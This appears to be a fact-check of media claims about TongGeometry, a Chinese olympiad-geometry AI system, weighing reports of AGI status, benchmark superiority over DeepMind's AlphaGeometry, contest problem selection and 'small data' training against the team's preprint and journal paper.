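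BIGAI's test for AGI would be even harder for TongGeometry to pass. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging AGI by how an agent behaves in a changing physical and social environment. The test's levels cover vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, but TongGeometry has no body or camera and no one to interact with.

BIGAI itself seems to treat TongGeometry as an ordinary research result. Its page on the paper reproduces the published abstract, which never mentions AGI. A BIGAI brochure from July 2026 lists seven names in its overview of the Tong series, but TongGeometry isn't among them. The brochure reserves the title of first AGI prototype for Tong Tong.

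A BIGAI web page is headlined *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* magazine reports Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough"). A note at the end discloses that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article, which suggests it was sponsored content. BIGAI's brochure lists the same article as a special report in *Science* and doesn't mention the support.

Yixin Zhu made a more modest claim about TongGeometry, telling reporters that its approach was key to developing AGI. This is a prediction about research, and results in geometry can't prove or disprove it. TongGeometry itself is not an AGI system, but that description spread. *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* (2026), an article on the AI news site Creati.ai, called it "an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) system". Song-Chun Zhu has complained about others using the term loosely. In remarks published in Geopolitechs'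 *What is AGI*, he said that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs who "use AGI as a term for fundraising".

### "Fully outperformed" DeepMind

Xinhua reported that TongGeometry had "fully outperformed" AlphaGeometry in both performance and range of capabilities. This is mostly right for the original AlphaGeometry. TongGeometry solved more problems on both benchmarks, apparently with much less hardware, and it proposes contest problems, which nobody used AlphaGeometry to do. The main reservation is that TongGeometry's own team assembled the larger benchmark, so the size of its lead there is uncertain.

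Yang's version is much stronger because it covers the international state of the art, not just one program. Its evidence was a comparison with the program DeepMind had published two years earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 had since matched TongGeometry's perfect score on the thirty IMO problems, and DeepMind had also built one of the general models that achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO.

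The claim would have been fairer in December 2024, when the preprint came out and Google DeepMind hadn't yet published its paper on AlphaGeometry2. Journals often take a year or more to publish a paper, and the team isn't to blame for advances in the field during that time. But a reporter who calls a system the world's best needs to check that it still is.

### All the geometry problems since 2000

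According to Xinhua, TongGeometry can solve every IMO geometry problem from 2000 onward in 38 minutes or less. That claim is based on the 30-problem benchmark, which leaves out problems that AlphaGeometry's input language couldn't express. Including the 2024 problem, TongGeometry's published results cover 31 of the 50 formal IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark as "the past 23 years of IMO geometry problems". A reader who doesn't know how the benchmark was chosen could easily misread that as every geometry problem from those years.

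Yang went further, making a claim about all the difficult olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years. The Chinese word he uses for olympiad mathematics, 奥数, isn't limited to the IMO. The team's own results contradict his claim, because TongGeometry failed to solve 42 of the 225 problems in the team's benchmark, which come from various olympiads.

### The three contest problems

Xinhua reported that organisers had "officially selected" three of TongGeometry's problems for the "2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (Beijing District)". The Beijing contest used only one of them. The other two were shortlisted for USEMO, an American contest, but not used. Xinhua also misnamed the Beijing contest, which was a preliminary round of the National High School Mathematics League. The Chinese Mathematical Olympiad is a later and more selective national contest.

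Yang names both contests correctly but counts all three problems as officially selected. Xinhua may therefore have made its mistake by shortening a sentence like Yang's, dropping the American contest but keeping the number of problems.

The reporters' mistake is understandable, since the published abstract also gives the wrong count, with three problems "selected for regional mathematical olympiads". The preprint's main text gives the correct count.

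Yang adds that this was the first time original problems by an AI had entered a high-level human contest. A shorter version of his article, *全球首个!国产AI出的题被收入高规格人类数学竞赛* (2026), makes the claim in its headline, which begins "World's first!" But two problems from GeoGen, Patrik Bak's program, had reached the IMO shortlist in 2020. TongGeometry's total of three includes shortlisted problems, and by that standard GeoGen was first by four years, at a more prestigious contest. Only one of TongGeometry's problems appeared on the final exam paper. Bak used GeoGen in creating Problem 4 of the 2022 IMO, so whether TongGeometry was the first to get a problem onto a final paper depends on how much of Bak's problem came from his program.

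Yang's article makes a second "world's first" claim that is better supported. He calls TongGeometry the first system that can both propose and solve problems. AlphaGeometry's generator also produced theorems with proofs, but its developers used them only for training, and GeoGen can't prove the problems it keeps. TongGeometry seems to be the first program to supply olympiads with both geometry problems and its own proofs.

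### Small data and synthetic data

Both reports criticise AlphaGeometry for relying heavily on large synthetic datasets and expensive computation, and contrast TongGeometry with it. Yixin Zhu told reporters that TongGeometry had achieved the "small data, big task" paradigm and that its approach "does not depend on massive labeled data".

TongGeometry's language models, like AlphaGeometry's, learned from synthetic problems to suggest constructions. TongGeometry's search generated 6.7 billion of these problems, compared with the 100 million that AlphaGeometry trained on, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 6.7 billion they used for training. They describe AlphaGeometry's way of finding auxiliary constructions as "a data-driven method similar to ours", which is hard to reconcile with the contrast the newspapers drew.

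The best argument for "small data" is that the search was guided by just 196 past olympiad problems. As far as the preprint shows, these are the only human geometry problems the team used to build its data. The engine, rather than people, labelled the training examples and wrote their proofs. The search also found nearly eight times as many configurations as AlphaGeometry's with a similar amount of computation. If much of that gain came from the 196 problems, a small amount of human data had a large effect. A student who studies a couple of hundred good problems and then practises alone learns in a roughly similar way.

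Zhang and colleagues don't report a search without the 196 problems, so the gain could have come mostly from the faster search or from restarting at promising figures. AlphaGeometry also has a better claim to "small data", if that means few human examples, because its sampler used no human problems, as its developers advertised in the title *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*.

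TongGeometry's models also apparently began as DeepSeek-Coder, which was already trained on an enormous amount of human-written code and text. This is a little awkward for BIGAI, which, according to CSET, chose not to pursue very large language models. The models are small by current standards, so using them doesn't directly contradict that choice, but they belong to the tradition that Song-Chun Zhu criticises. He has compared such models to parrots, which imitate, and the AI he wants to build to crows, which pursue their own goals.

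Zhao and colleagues trained InternGeometry for geometry on 13,000 examples, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "small data", even allowing for its base model's earlier training.

"Big task" fits even less well. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a big task is a wide range of problems that one system handles with common sense. Olympiad geometry is hard, but it's a single narrow subject with fixed rules. Learning it from a very large dataset is what the paper called "big data for small tasks". For a geometry program, though, a generator that can produce unlimited correct examples is a great advantage.

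### The two abstracts

Between the preprint and the journal, Zhang and colleagues toned down most of their abstract:

| | Preprint, December 2024 | Journal, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of theorems | "the most extensive repository of geometry theorems to date" | "a larger repository of geometry theorems" |
| Comparison with people | "outperforming gold medalists for the first time" | "outperforming average top human competitors on this specific dataset" |
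| Access | "fostering widespread democratization of its use" | "requires only consumer-grade computing resources" |
| Role | "acts like a geometry coach" | "both a mathematical discoverer and a solver" |

The later wording is easier to defend because "larger" compares TongGeometry's collection with those of existing systems, while "most extensive to date" would require knowing about every collection in the world. Dropping "for the first time" was also right, because AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method had already passed the gold medallists' average on the same thirty problems.

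The new abstract also describes TongGeometry as "becoming an artificial intelligence system to achieve this dual capability", which reads as though someone replaced "the first" with "an" and changed nothing else. Yang turned this claim into "world's first", and it was probably the most defensible of the claims.

The new abstract repeats the wrong count of three in the preprint abstract's contest claim. It also leaves out that the team proposed ten theorems, which the preprint's abstract mentioned, so a reader can't see how many proposals failed.

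### Coverage outside mainland China

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, also opened with national rivalry, saying that a Chinese system outperformed "its US competitors" in less than half the time. The time comparison is unsound. The article's second sentence repeats the claim that three problems appeared in contests.

The rest of the article is much better than the opening. It attributes the claims to the developers, gives the size and dates of the benchmark, and explains that the Beijing contest chose one problem while two others made the American shortlist. It also quotes a caveat from the journal paper, in which the team writes "we do not claim" that TongGeometry is better at geometry in general than an average IMO gold medallist. Yang and Xinhua omitted this caveat when reporting on the same paper. Peking University reprinted the Hong Kong article on its English news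 site.

None of the three articles quotes an expert from outside the team. Yang writes that academics and the competition world have recognised TongGeometry's originality, but he doesn't name any of them. Other researchers' papers are better evidence of its reputation. ByteDance built its own geometry prover on TongGeometry's design, while the LeanGeo paper lists TongGeometry among systems whose use of diagrams can make their reasoning unsound.

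Western reports and papers about AlphaGeometry also exaggerate somewhat. Fortune (2024) called the program a breakthrough. The title of the *Nature* paper suggests that AlphaGeometry solves olympiad geometry, but the program solved only 54% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Google DeepMind later claimed to be first to reach gold-medallist performance with AlphaGeometry2, and addressed an earlier claim in a footnote. Such exaggeration is common in research publicity, and the claim that TongGeometry solves all IMO geometry is not much worse. Calling a geometry program an AGI system is worse because it tells readers that the program can do things it can't, whereas calling it a breakthrough is a matter of opinion.

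A more accurate description of TongGeometry's standing appeared in Scientific American before either Chinese report. An article about AlphaGeometry2 said the program scored 84% on IMO geometry, and that teams in India and China had reached gold-medal level the year before "on a smaller subset" of the problems. The article doesn't name the Chinese system, but the description fits TongGeometry.
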